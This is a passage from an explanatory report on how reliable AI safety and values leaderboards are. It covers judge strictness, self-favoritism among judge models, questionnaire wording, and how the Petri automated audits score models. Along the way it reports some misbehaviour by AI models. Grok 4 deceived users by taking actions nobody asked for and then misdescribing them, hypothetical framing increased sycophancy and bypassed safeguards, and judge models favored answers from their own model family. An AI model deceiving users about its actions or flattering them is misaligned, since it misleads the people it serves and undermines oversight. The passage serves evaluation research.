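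The disagreements were mostly between models with similar rates. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often the instructions disagreed about the order of each pair:

| Pair | Resamples with a reversal |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 51.5% |

DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every instruction, and no other model ranked below it in more than 1% of resamples. MiniMax M2 had the lowest harmful rate under every instruction, tying with GPT-4.1 under one. The last row of the table shows that first place was less secure than last place, although Zhang calls both ends of the ranking stable.

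These percentages look alarming partly because a pair of models counts as reversed even if only one instruction changes their order. In the original data, Kimi K2.5 was safer than Claude Sonnet under 11 of the 12 instructions, so two instructions picked at random would rank that pair differently only 17% of the time.

### Severity and interaction

To see why the rates can move so far while the order hardly changes, split each score into three parts:

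score = model effect + judge severity + model-by-judge interaction

Each of Zhang's instructions counts as a separate judge here. The model effect is how a model does on average across judges, and severity is how strict a judge is on average across models. The interaction is how much stricter or more lenient a judge is with a particular model than those averages predict. Severity cancels out when the same judge scores two models, so only the interaction can change their order.

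Three of the 12 instructions illustrate this with their harmful-response rates:

| Model | Atomic, persona, wording 2 | Holistic, neutral, wording 3 | Holistic, persona, wording 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 29.0% |
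| Average | 5.7% | 17.6% | 12.9% |

The average in the second column is three times the average in the first, but the models rank in the same order. In the third column, the average is between those two, and Claude Sonnet and GLM-5 swap places.

GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet under nine of the 12 instructions and a lower one under two, with one tie. GLM-5's rate averaged almost 4 points higher under the atomic instructions, but the two models were level under the holistic ones. The choice between atomic and holistic instructions therefore had a considerable effect on the gap between these two models, though it had little effect on the overall harmful rate.

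An interaction can change the gaps between models without reordering them. Of the variation among the 72 rates in Zhang's full table, 71% comes from the models, 18% from the strictness of the instruction and 11% from the interaction between the two. Most of that interaction only widens existing gaps. Between the first two columns above, for example, DeepSeek V3's rate rises by 24 points and MiniMax M2's doesn't change. Assuming that each model's rate rises with strictness at its own steady pace explains 87% of the interaction, which leaves little more than 1% of the total variation for anything else. This is probably because strictness affects only borderline responses, and a model that refuses outright produces few of those.

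The six models' scores were also fairly far apart. Neighbors in Zhang's ranking differ by about 5 points on average, compared with 2.1 on Prolific's leaderboard. The same judge effects would probably reorder more models if their scores were closer together.

### Changing the judge model as well

In a second experiment, Zhang divided the instructions among three judge models. Claude Sonnet used the first two wordings of the atomic instructions, MiniMax M2 used the first two wordings of the holistic ones, and GLM-5 used all the third wordings. The mean tau fell to 0.74, so two judges typically disagreed on the order of two of the 15 pairs of models.

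With the strict third wordings, GLM-5 was a more lenient judge than Claude Sonnet, with an average harmful rate of 14.2% against 17.0%. GLM-5's overall average was higher than Claude Sonnet's 7.9% and MiniMax M2's 8.6%, but GLM-5 had only those strict wordings. Because each judge had different instructions, the experiment can't show how much of the extra disagreement came from the judge models. All three judges were also among the six ranked models, so any favoritism towards their own responses would have added to the disagreement.

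Neither experiment shows which judge or instruction is most accurate, because Zhang had no human labels. The experiments also used one fixed response per request, so they don't measure the noise from the target models' randomness or from the wording of their prompts.

### Counting ambiguous verdicts

Models can also change rank if the publisher scores the same verdicts differently. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 models of at most 4 billion parameters on HarmBench and other benchmarks. GPT-4o judged each response safe, harmful or ambiguous, and the usual scoring gives these verdicts 1, 0 and 0.5 points. On HarmBench, an ambiguous response is one that neither complies with the request nor clearly refuses it.

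Three of the models show how much depends on that 0.5:

| | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1% | 22% | 1% |
| Ambiguous | 86% | 18% | 26% |
| Safe | 13% | 59% | 73% |
| Score if ambiguous counts as half | 56% | 69% | 86% |
| Score if ambiguous counts as safe | 99% | 78% | 99% |
| Score if ambiguous counts as harmful | 13% | 59% | 73% |
| Score without ambiguous responses | 93% | 73% | 99% |

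GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, ties for first place among the 26 models if ambiguous responses count as safe, but for 22nd if they count as harmful. Shaik and colleagues found that ambiguous verdicts were more common when responses were less fluent or strayed from the request, so GPT-2 Small probably has a low harmful rate because its responses are incoherent. Gemma 2 2B ranks near the top either way because it usually refuses clearly.

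Shaik and colleagues also compared two judges on 16 of the models. GPT-4o labeled 55% of the HarmBench responses ambiguous, and with it as the judge, a model's best and worst ranks under the different scoring rules were 7.4 places apart on average. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, they were 4.5 places apart. In only 4% of cases did one judge label a response safe and the other label it harmful. In another 21%, exactly one of them labeled it ambiguous. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts, GPT-4o labeled only 6% of responses ambiguous, and the average gap between a model's best and worst ranks was less than one place.

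Larger models give far fewer ambiguous responses, so this problem should be smaller on most alignment leaderboards. But Prolific's judge can give a borderline mark of 3 out of 5, which Petrova and Burden count as a failure in their pass rate.

A pass mark can also stop a judge's severity from cancelling out. Suppose model A scores 5 on 70% of scenarios and 2 on the rest, while model B scores 5 on 50%, 4 on 25% and 2 on the rest. With a pass mark of 4, B passes 75% of scenarios and A passes 70%. A judge that gives every response one point less would put A ahead by 70% to 50%, even though the gap between their average scores would stay the same.

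### Does Claude favor Claude?

Prolific's judge, Claude Opus 4.5, ranks itself and another Claude model in the top two places. Other research gives some reason to worry about this.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open models, with judges and answers from each. The simplest test for favoritism, whether a judge supports its own family's answers more than other families' answers, mostly measured answer quality. It made the Qwen judge look heavily biased (16.0 points) and the Yi judge unbiased (−0.4), because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. To isolate the interaction between judge and answer family, the study then compared the judges on the same answers. Every family's answers got more support from their own family's judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and the difference was 7.6 points for both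 Qwen and Yi.

Familiarity may partly explain why judges favor text from their own model family. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, word for word, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. This is only an association, because text could be both more predictable and better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges that ranked eight medical answers placed their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than other judges did.

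Petrova and Burden checked for favoritism by having three judges score about 450 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average of 4.06 out of 5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave 4.15. GPT-5.2 was much stricter, at 3.43, or 0.63 below Claude. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with GPT-5.2's and 0.72 with Gemini's, so the judges broadly agreed about which responses were better. But these correlations cover conversations ranging from clear failures to perfect responses, so they are little evidence of whether the judges would agree on the order of two models a tenth of a point apart.

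Claude rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini also rated them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35. After adjusting for how each judge uses the scale, Petrova and Burden estimated Claude's favoritism at 0.01 points.

That is good evidence against strong favoritism, but it comes without a margin of error. The published correlation and standard deviations imply that the difference between the scores Claude and GPT-5.2 give the same conversation has a standard deviation of about 1 point. If one in eight of the conversations came from Claude models, as in the full test, the favoritism estimate has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.28 points. Favoritism could therefore still explain Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 0.13-point lead over third-placed GPT-5.2 (4.66 to 4.53), but it is unlikely to explain the 0.38-point lead over GPT-5 Mini, the next model from another company.

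Reducing the margin to 0.13 points would take only about 2,100 conversations, a tenth of the full test. Averaging the three judges' scores would also reduce the effect of any one judge's favoritism.

Petrova and Burden also compared Claude's scores with human ratings. Five people rated each of 50 conversations, and their average scores correlated at 0.84 with Claude's. This was a fairly demanding test, because 30 of the conversations were borderline cases. But 50 conversations is only about two for each of the 24 models, far too few to show whether Claude scores some models more harshly than others. Claude and the human raters also rarely agreed about which of the listed failures a response contained, even when they gave it similar scores.

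### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

If evaluators know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can correct the pass rate. Let q₁ be the share of acceptable responses that the judge passes and q₀ the share of unacceptable responses that it fails. A model with a true pass rate of θ then has an expected observed pass rate of

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term counts the acceptable responses that pass, and the second counts the unacceptable ones that pass by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

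θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. One of its examples is a judge that passes 90% of good responses and fails 70% of bad ones. With that judge, if one model has an observed pass rate of 72%, its corrected rate is (0.72 − 0.30)/0.60, or 70%. If another has an observed rate of 66%, its corrected rate is 60%. The gap between the two models grows from 6 points to 10, but their order stays the same. If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the correction cannot change a ranking.

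It doesn't make the lead more certain either, because dividing by 0.60 enlarges the noise as well as the gap. The error rates themselves are also estimates, from responses that people have labeled. With n scenarios, m₁ responses labeled acceptable and m₀ labeled unacceptable, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

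With 900 scenarios and 100 labeled responses of each kind, the correction raises the standard error for the model with an observed rate of 72% from 1.5 points to 4.9. The 95% interval for its corrected rate runs from about 60% to 80%. With unlimited scenarios, the standard error would still be 4.2 points, so the number of human labels is the main limit on precision.

The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 test items and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while ordinary intervals around the raw rate almost always missed it. With fewer labels, the corrected interval can be too wide to be useful. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labeled items for each of two experimental conditions, and the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

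The correction can make a comparison much less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested it on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates increased that deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3.

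The judge was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its score on q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from each model's human-labeled results and uses the judge to refine them. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true lead.

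Correcting a leaderboard's scores safely therefore requires human labels for every model. At 200 labels per model, Prolific's 24 models would need 4,800 labels, whereas Petrova and Burden collected 250 human ratings to check their judge.

### Giving sharper judges more weight

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, propose a way to use several judges without any human labels. Each judge compares answers from two models and picks the better one. The probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

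1/(1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where s is a model's quality and γₖ is how sharply the judge separates good models from bad. In one panel of eight judges, γ ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. If one model is better than another by 1 unit of quality, the sharpest of those judges prefers it 97% of the time and the dullest 51% of the time. The method finds the values of s and γ that best fit all the choices, so a judge that picks almost at random has little influence on the ranking.

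On Chatbot Arena data with ten AI judges, this weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first and raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. But GPT-4 led Claude-v1 by only 0.003 units, and the interval around GPT-4's score was 0.43 units wide, so the two were practically tied. In a panel of six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. That comparison somewhat favors the method, because the reference ranking came from the same method with more data.

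The formula assumes that all judges would put the models in the same order and differ only in how sharply they separate them. This assumption fits the stretched gaps in Zhang's results, but not the swap between GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet or a judge's preference for its own model family. The method also gives a judge a high weight for agreeing with the panel's overall ranking, whether or not that ranking is right. If most judges share a bias, the method can count that bias as quality and give less weight to a judge that lacks it. Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work and recommend choosing judges from several model families.

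## Questionnaires on models' values: how wording moves the answer

Some rankings need no judge because the models answer multiple-choice questions about moral, political or cultural values. Researchers compare the answers with a target, such as the average answers of people in one country, and the closest model ranks first. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that used surveys to assess models' values. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) ranks models by how well they match countries' cultural values. The *LLM Moral Values Leaderboard* ranks models by how closely their preferences in text adventures agree with another model's moral labels.

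A questionnaire avoids the noise a judge adds, but someone still has to decide how to phrase each question, how to list the options and what form the answer should take. Like a judge's strictness, these choices change the ranking only if they shift some models' scores more than others'.

### Four set-ups, four rankings

Libovický gave four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. He put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and scored each model against a country by averaging the squared differences between the model's answers and the country's average answers. A score of 0 is a perfect match. The United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart on this measure, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart.

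Some prompts asked for a number only and others for a justification first. The models also generated their answers in two ways, either always taking the most probable next word or sampling among the probable ones. The distances from American answers were:

| Model | Number only, most probable | Number only, sampled | Justified, most probable | Justified, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 (3rd) | 0.073 (3rd) | 0.088 (1st) | 0.059 (2nd) |
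| Mistral 7B | 0.094 (2nd) | 0.041 (1st) | 0.188 (3rd) | 0.022 (1st) |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 (4th) | 0.059 (2nd) | 0.130 (2nd) | 0.125 (4th) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 (1st) | 0.074 (4th) | 0.199 (4th) | 0.062 (3rd) |

The average Kendall's tau between two of these rankings is −0.06, so they agree no better than random orders. The average across Zhang's 12 judge instructions was 0.89. Some of the gaps are tiny, but Mistral's score ranges from about the distance between two Western countries to far more than the distance between Germany and Iran. These are small, old models, and only one of the two choices concerns the prompt, so the table probably shows an unusually bad case.

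### Forcing a choice

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues had raised the problem two years earlier in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They studied the Political Compass Test, which scores people on a left–right economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian social scale. The test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models used prompts meant to force a choice.

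Without pressure to pick an option, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never picked one. The model that picked one most often did so for only about three-quarters of the propositions. In a sample of the responses that didn't pick an option, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% gave arguments for both sides.

They also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a stance in free text, such as a blog post. On about a third of the propositions (19 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral), each model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition changed in the other direction.

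Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed in *Randomness, Not Representation* that leaving out a neutral option can change a model's answers. Other researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues had the model compare 11 countries in pairs on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it again favored some countries. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

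The forced answers could still matter if a model had to make such a choice in practice, for example when allocating aid. But they are a poor guide to what the model would tell an ordinary user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) makes the same objection to questionnaires in general, because they record a preference even where the model would normally decline to give one. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) used open-ended prompts and mostly got balanced lists of views. The paper suggests the left-wing lean in earlier studies may come from the forced-choice format.

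Free answers, however, again need a judge to score them. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes. When the models discussed survey statements in their own words, GPT-5 Mini's estimated rate of authoritarian answers was 22.5%, with a 95% interval of 11.4% to 46.7%. The interval is wide largely because it allows for errors in the judges' estimated accuracy. Rates were much lower when the models did realistic tasks such as writing a policy statement, so the format also affected how authoritarian the models appeared.

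### Order, labels and phrasing

In their main survey experiment, Khan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, varied whether the model had to answer with an option's number or its full text. These changes often moved a model's answers further than a typical country is from the international average (more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries, on a scale from 0 to 1).

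That is a serious problem for saying which country a model resembles. It is weaker evidence against a ranking of models, because it measures how far each model's answers move, not whether the models' order changes.

Order matters partly because models sometimes favor an option for its position. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the scoring formula of the Political Compass Test, whose two scales run from −10 to +10. A model that always picked the first option would score 0.0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social one, which would look clearly authoritarian whatever the propositions said. Debevc and colleagues therefore used four arrangements, with the options and their labels each in normal and reversed order, so that a preference for one position averages out to zero.

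The order of the answer options can even reverse a finding. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how models' answers changed with the mix of opinions in their training texts. Listing the options in reverse usually reversed the direction of the change.

Changing the wording of the instruction or the answer labels can affect a model's answers more than rewording the question. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) gave personality tests to 13 small models, each playing five different characters. It used five equivalent versions each of the instruction, the question, the answer labels and the character description, giving 625 combinations. Switching between two equivalent prompts typically moved the answers by half a point to one point on a five-point scale. In most models, the instruction and the labels (such as 1–5 or A–E) had the largest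 effects. For many questions, these supposedly irrelevant changes explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of character did.

The same word can also move two models' scores in opposite directions. Röttger and colleagues tried ten phrasings of the opening question. Mistral's economic score moved left, from −3.6 to −6.0, when they asked how it "perceives" the propositions instead of asking for its "perspective". GPT-3.5's score moved right, from −3.2 to −1.5, when they asked how it "perceives" them instead of telling it to "state" its opinion. Shifts like these can reorder a ranking, although both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with all ten phrasings.

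Other small edits have little effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models who was to blame in 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum. Deleting a sentence or changing a trivial detail flipped 7.5% of the verdicts, while repeating the same prompt produced disagreement in 4–13% of cases. Changing the structure of the task, such as whether the explanation came before the verdict, mattered much more, with verdicts agreeing only 67.6% of the time. This disagreement is probably higher than usual, because the sample contained equal numbers of each verdict and therefore many ambiguous disputes, where verdicts flip most easily.

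### Changing the language

Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight models in 14 languages. Changing the language often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. When the models played characters with different politics, the characters usually stayed in the same order in every language. Debevc and colleagues therefore attribute the shifts to measurement drift rather than to different political views in each language.

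*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), which tested whether models' responses suit Arab culture, reaches a different conclusion. Translating its 1,623 Arabic prompts into English and Chinese lowered the scores of every model but one. Gemini 3.1's score fell from 3.92 out of 5 in Arabic to 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese. The paper concludes that models' cultural values depend on the language used, and that Arabic speakers who switch languages get a less suitable assistant.

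The ranking can stay the same even when the scores fall. Allam-7B, a model specialized in Arabic, scored 3.47 in Arabic, 2.97 in English and 2.50 in Chinese. Gemini scored higher in all three languages, by 0.29 to 0.57 points.

### Rewording alignment tests

Opinion surveys may be unusually sensitive to wording because many of their questions have no obviously right answer. To see whether alignment tests are also sensitive to wording, participants in an AI safety training program spent five days in 2026 rewording prompts from three tests, which covered honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested 14 models on 26 variations, ranging from typos to changes of tone.

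Most prompt variations raised misalignment in some models or tests and lowered it in others. More capable models were not clearly steadier, and deeper changes did not have clearly larger effects than typos. On the sycophancy test, though, almost every model's score varied more across wordings than across repeated runs of the same prompt.

One variation, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently increased sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, mostly because of some older Llama models. Earlier research had found that hypothetical framing can bypass models' safeguards, which makes the result more plausible. But 26 variations on three tests give 78 combinations, and about four of those would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

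The experiment was also too small to measure most effects. It used only two original prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, and ran each variation four times. A model's honesty score for one variation is based on about eight responses. At a pass rate of 50%, eight independent responses give a standard error of 18 percentage points, and responses to the same prompt are not fully independent. With so few original prompts, the results may also reflect those particular situations more than honesty or sycophancy in general.

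Many scores were close to 0 or 1, which hides the effect of wording. Suppose a rewording doubles the odds that a model passes. A pass rate of 50% rises to 67%, but a pass rate of 98% only rises to 99%. The model at 98% looks steadier even though the rewording doubled its odds too. Inconsistent results from this experiment are therefore weak evidence either way about whether wording matters.

### Stable answers and similar models

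Some tests have found much more stable values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 15,000 questions built from requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offers four actions that reflect different basic values, such as security or achievement. Across five versions of the prompt, the standard deviation was 2.5% of the average score, compared with 9.3% for a conventional values questionnaire. The models' questionnaire answers in English and Chinese also correlated at 0.954 or higher.

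A reliable ranking requires both stable answers and models that differ from one another. The models in this test barely differed, with a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 between every pair in how often they chose each of the ten values. Suppose wording adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability is 25/26, or 0.96. If the true scores also have a standard deviation of 1 point, the reliability is 0.5.

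Huang and colleagues also found that the values a model endorsed on the questionnaire poorly predicted the actions it chose. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for a group of 47 people. So even a perfectly stable questionnaire ranking might not predict which model gives advice closest to the target.

### Averaging over wordings

If the exact wording is arbitrary, evaluators can treat it as a random draw from all the reasonable ways to ask the question. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) pooled the answers to 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey question, after finding that even the capital letter in "God" could affect the answers. Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 combinations of language, instruction, labels and other features for each condition.

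For two models that answer Q questions in each of W wordings, the standard error of the gap between them is roughly

√(V_wording/W + V_question/Q)

where V_wording is the variance of the gap from one wording to another and V_question is its variance from one question to another. More questions shrink only the second term. With a single wording, the first term stays the same however long the questionnaire is, just as adding questions cannot remove the effect of using a single judge.

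Suppose models A and B answer 500 questions, each scored out of 100, in ten wordings. A's lead over B in each wording is 5, 7, −2, 4, 6, 3, 8, 1, 5 and 3 points. An evaluator who happened to use only the third wording would rank B first. Over all ten, A leads by an average of 4 points, and the leads have a standard deviation of 2.9. If the choice of questions adds a standard error of 1 point, the possible designs compare as follows:

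| Design | Error from wording | Error from questions | 95% margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 500 questions | 2.9 | 1.0 | ±6.1 |
| 1 wording, 2,000 questions | 2.9 | 0.5 | ±5.9 |
| 10 wordings, 500 questions | 0.9 | 1.0 | ±2.7 |

A 4-point lead is distinguishable only with ten wordings. Quadrupling the number of questions hardly helps. (Estimating the wording variance from just ten wordings adds some uncertainty of its own, which widens the last margin to about 3.1 points at most.)

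An evaluator could use ten wordings without adding any questions by splitting the 500 questions at random into ten groups of 50 and using a different wording for each group. If each wording shifts the gap by about the same amount on every question, this divides the wording variance by ten. However, 50 questions are too few to measure each wording's effect precisely.

The reliability of the average depends on which wordings are sampled. Ten versions that replace "opinion" with "view" or "thoughts" would give too narrow a margin, because they would miss the effects of instructions and answer labels, which were larger in most of the models that Schwager and colleagues tested.

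Running the same prompt repeatedly is no substitute for rewording it. If a model is set to always take its most probable answer, repeated runs will usually agree, which can make it look certain when two options are almost equally likely. Debevc and colleagues found that under this setting, answers vary less within each prompt but more between prompts.

### When the answer should change

Averaging a model's answers over different wordings makes sense only if the differences between the answers are errors. People's moral judgments also depend on context, often for good reason. Someone might smuggle illegal medicine for their own child but not for a stranger, and that difference would not be measurement error.

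Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models moral dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a rule. To separate the effects of format from those of morally relevant details, they averaged each model's answers over three ways of asking, two option orders and ten runs. They changed the details by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering, or replacing strangers with family. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, the same kinds of change moved answers by 8 to 12 points.

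On average, the shift was about the same size for strict models as for lenient ones, so a ranking with large gaps would mostly stay the same, but a close ranking might not. Suppose model A breaks the rule in 20% of dilemmas about strangers and model B in 24%. If putting family at stake adds 15 points for A and 5 for B, A rises to 35% and B to 29%, so B becomes the stricter model. Averaging the two situations gives 27.5% for A and 26.5% for B, which hides a difference that a user might care about by making the models look nearly the same.

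If the shift in answers caused by rewording is measurement error, a leaderboard should average over many wordings and publish one ranking with wider intervals. If the shift reflects a real difference in behavior between contexts, the leaderboard should publish a separate ranking for each context, and perhaps another for how much each model's answers shift. Testing more paraphrases will make each of those rankings more precise but will not turn them into a single ranking.

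The order of the options and the style of their labels have no bearing on the question, so any effect they have on a model's answer is an error. Other changes are harder to classify. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a dispute from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts. The facts were meant to stay the same, but a reader might reasonably trust a neutral account more than one from a narrator defending themselves. How to treat differences between languages depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator who wants one overall score can average over languages, while a company with mostly Arabic-speaking users needs the results in Arabic.

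Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people will use them and limiting any claims to that setting. For a leaderboard, that means a title such as "political opinions in English blog posts" instead of "political values". A sycophancy leaderboard should report results for hypothetical questions in a separate column, since users do ask such questions and a model that flatters them only in hypotheticals still has a fault.

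## Petri's automated audits: why 1,086 scores are not 1,086 observations

Petri, the Anthropic tool that supplied some of Prolific's scenarios, has a second language model write a new conversation for each target model, whereas a questionnaire gives every model the same wording. Petri's results therefore don't depend on a single phrasing, but they depend on which model writes the conversations, and that model may test some targets harder than others.

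### How an audit works

Each audit starts from a seed instruction, a short text describing the situation to set up. In some seeds, the target model receives private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. An auditor model reads the seed, writes the user's messages and invents the results of any tools the target uses. The auditor reacts to what the target does, so two conversations from the same seed can differ considerably. Judge models then read the transcript and score it on behaviors such as deceiving the user or helping with misuse. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better for nearly all behaviors.

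Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) compares models from several companies. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran all 181 seeds once on every target, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) each scored every transcript once, so each target received 1,086 scores on each behavior.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the strongest results, and Anthropic says they "perform similarly well" without ranking one above the other. Some differences further down were clearer, such as Grok 4's tendency to deceive users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it when questioned.

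Anthropic's other comparisons don't establish a clear leader either. In Petri's first release, in October 2025, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead of GPT-5 "by a slight margin" on 111 scenarios. Anthropic ran another comparison, with newer auditors and judges, for the April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) of Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of that model was "consistently at or near the front of the field", which is compatible with a tie. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, compares Mythos 5.1 only with other Claude models in its summary of the behavioral audit.

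### What the error bars might cover

The January charts have error bars, which Anthropic labels as 95% confidence intervals without giving the formula. The April system card reports scores averaged across the three judges for each transcript and then over 362 "investigations" per target. This suggests an interval based on 362 transcript averages, though the card doesn't state this.

Even 362 is probably too high a count of independent observations. It matches 181 seeds each run by two auditors, so each situation appears twice. *Petri*, a third-party summary of the April comparison, describes the 362 investigations as 362 seed scenarios, which would make the test twice as broad as it was.

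The number of useful seeds may be much smaller still for any one behavior. A seed about drug synthesis is a poor test of whether a model flatters its users. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out a behavior, and calls that number largely arbitrary. If only 20 of the 181 seeds can bring out deception, the other 161 add scores near zero for every target, and the gap between two targets depends on 40 transcripts from each.

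### Five sources of error

To see how much the 1,086 scores are worth, split their variation into variance components, the parts due to each source. To leave out judge strictness and seed difficulty, which move every target alike, measure each score against the average of all targets with the same seed, auditor and judge. The variance of a model's average score is then

V_seed/181 + V_transcript/362 + V_score/1,086 + V_auditor/2 + V_judge/3

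V_seed is how much the model's relative performance varies from one situation, or seed, to another. V_transcript is the variation between conversations from the same seed, and V_score is the remaining disagreement between scores of a single transcript. V_auditor and V_judge are the model-by-auditor and model-by-judge variances, which are large if some auditors or judges are unusually hard on particular models.

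Anthropic does not publish these components, so the ones below are invented. Scores are out of 100.

| Source | Variance | Divided by | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 144 | 181 | 0.80 |
| Transcript | 100 | 362 | 0.28 |
| Single score | 64 | 1,086 | 0.06 |
| Model-by-auditor | 4 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Model-by-judge | 2.25 | 3 | 0.75 |

The contributions add up to about 3.9, and the square root gives a standard error of 1.97 points. The auditor component makes up only about 1% of the variance in single scores but half of the variance in the average, because averaging divides it by two rather than by hundreds.

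The usual ways to calculate an interval miss most of this error. With the same invented components, treating all 1,086 scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.54 points, and using the 362 transcript averages gives 0.86. Clustering by seed, as Miller recommends for related questions, gives 1.06, which fully covers the first three terms but omits the auditors and judges. If two models are 4 points apart, the first method puts the gap at 5.3 standard errors, which looks conclusive. With all five terms, the gap is 1.4 standard errors, and the two models are not distinguishable.

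The auditor term belongs in the formula only if the auditors are a sample from a larger set. The case for treating them as a complete list is much weaker than it was for Prolific's 37 behaviors, because hardly anyone wants to know how a model behaves specifically when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 pretend to be its users. The auditors stand in for everyone who might talk to the model, which two auditors can do only roughly.

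### More seeds or more auditors?

Adding seeds shrinks the first three terms and leaves the last two unchanged. The table uses the same components to compare several designs. The margin applies to the gap between two models.

| Seeds | Auditors | Judges | Transcripts per target | Standard error | 95% margin for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | 2 | 3 | 362 | 1.97 | ±5.5 |
| 272 | 2 | 3 | 544 | 1.87 | ±5.2 |
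| 1,810 | 2 | 3 | 3,620 | 1.69 | ±4.7 |
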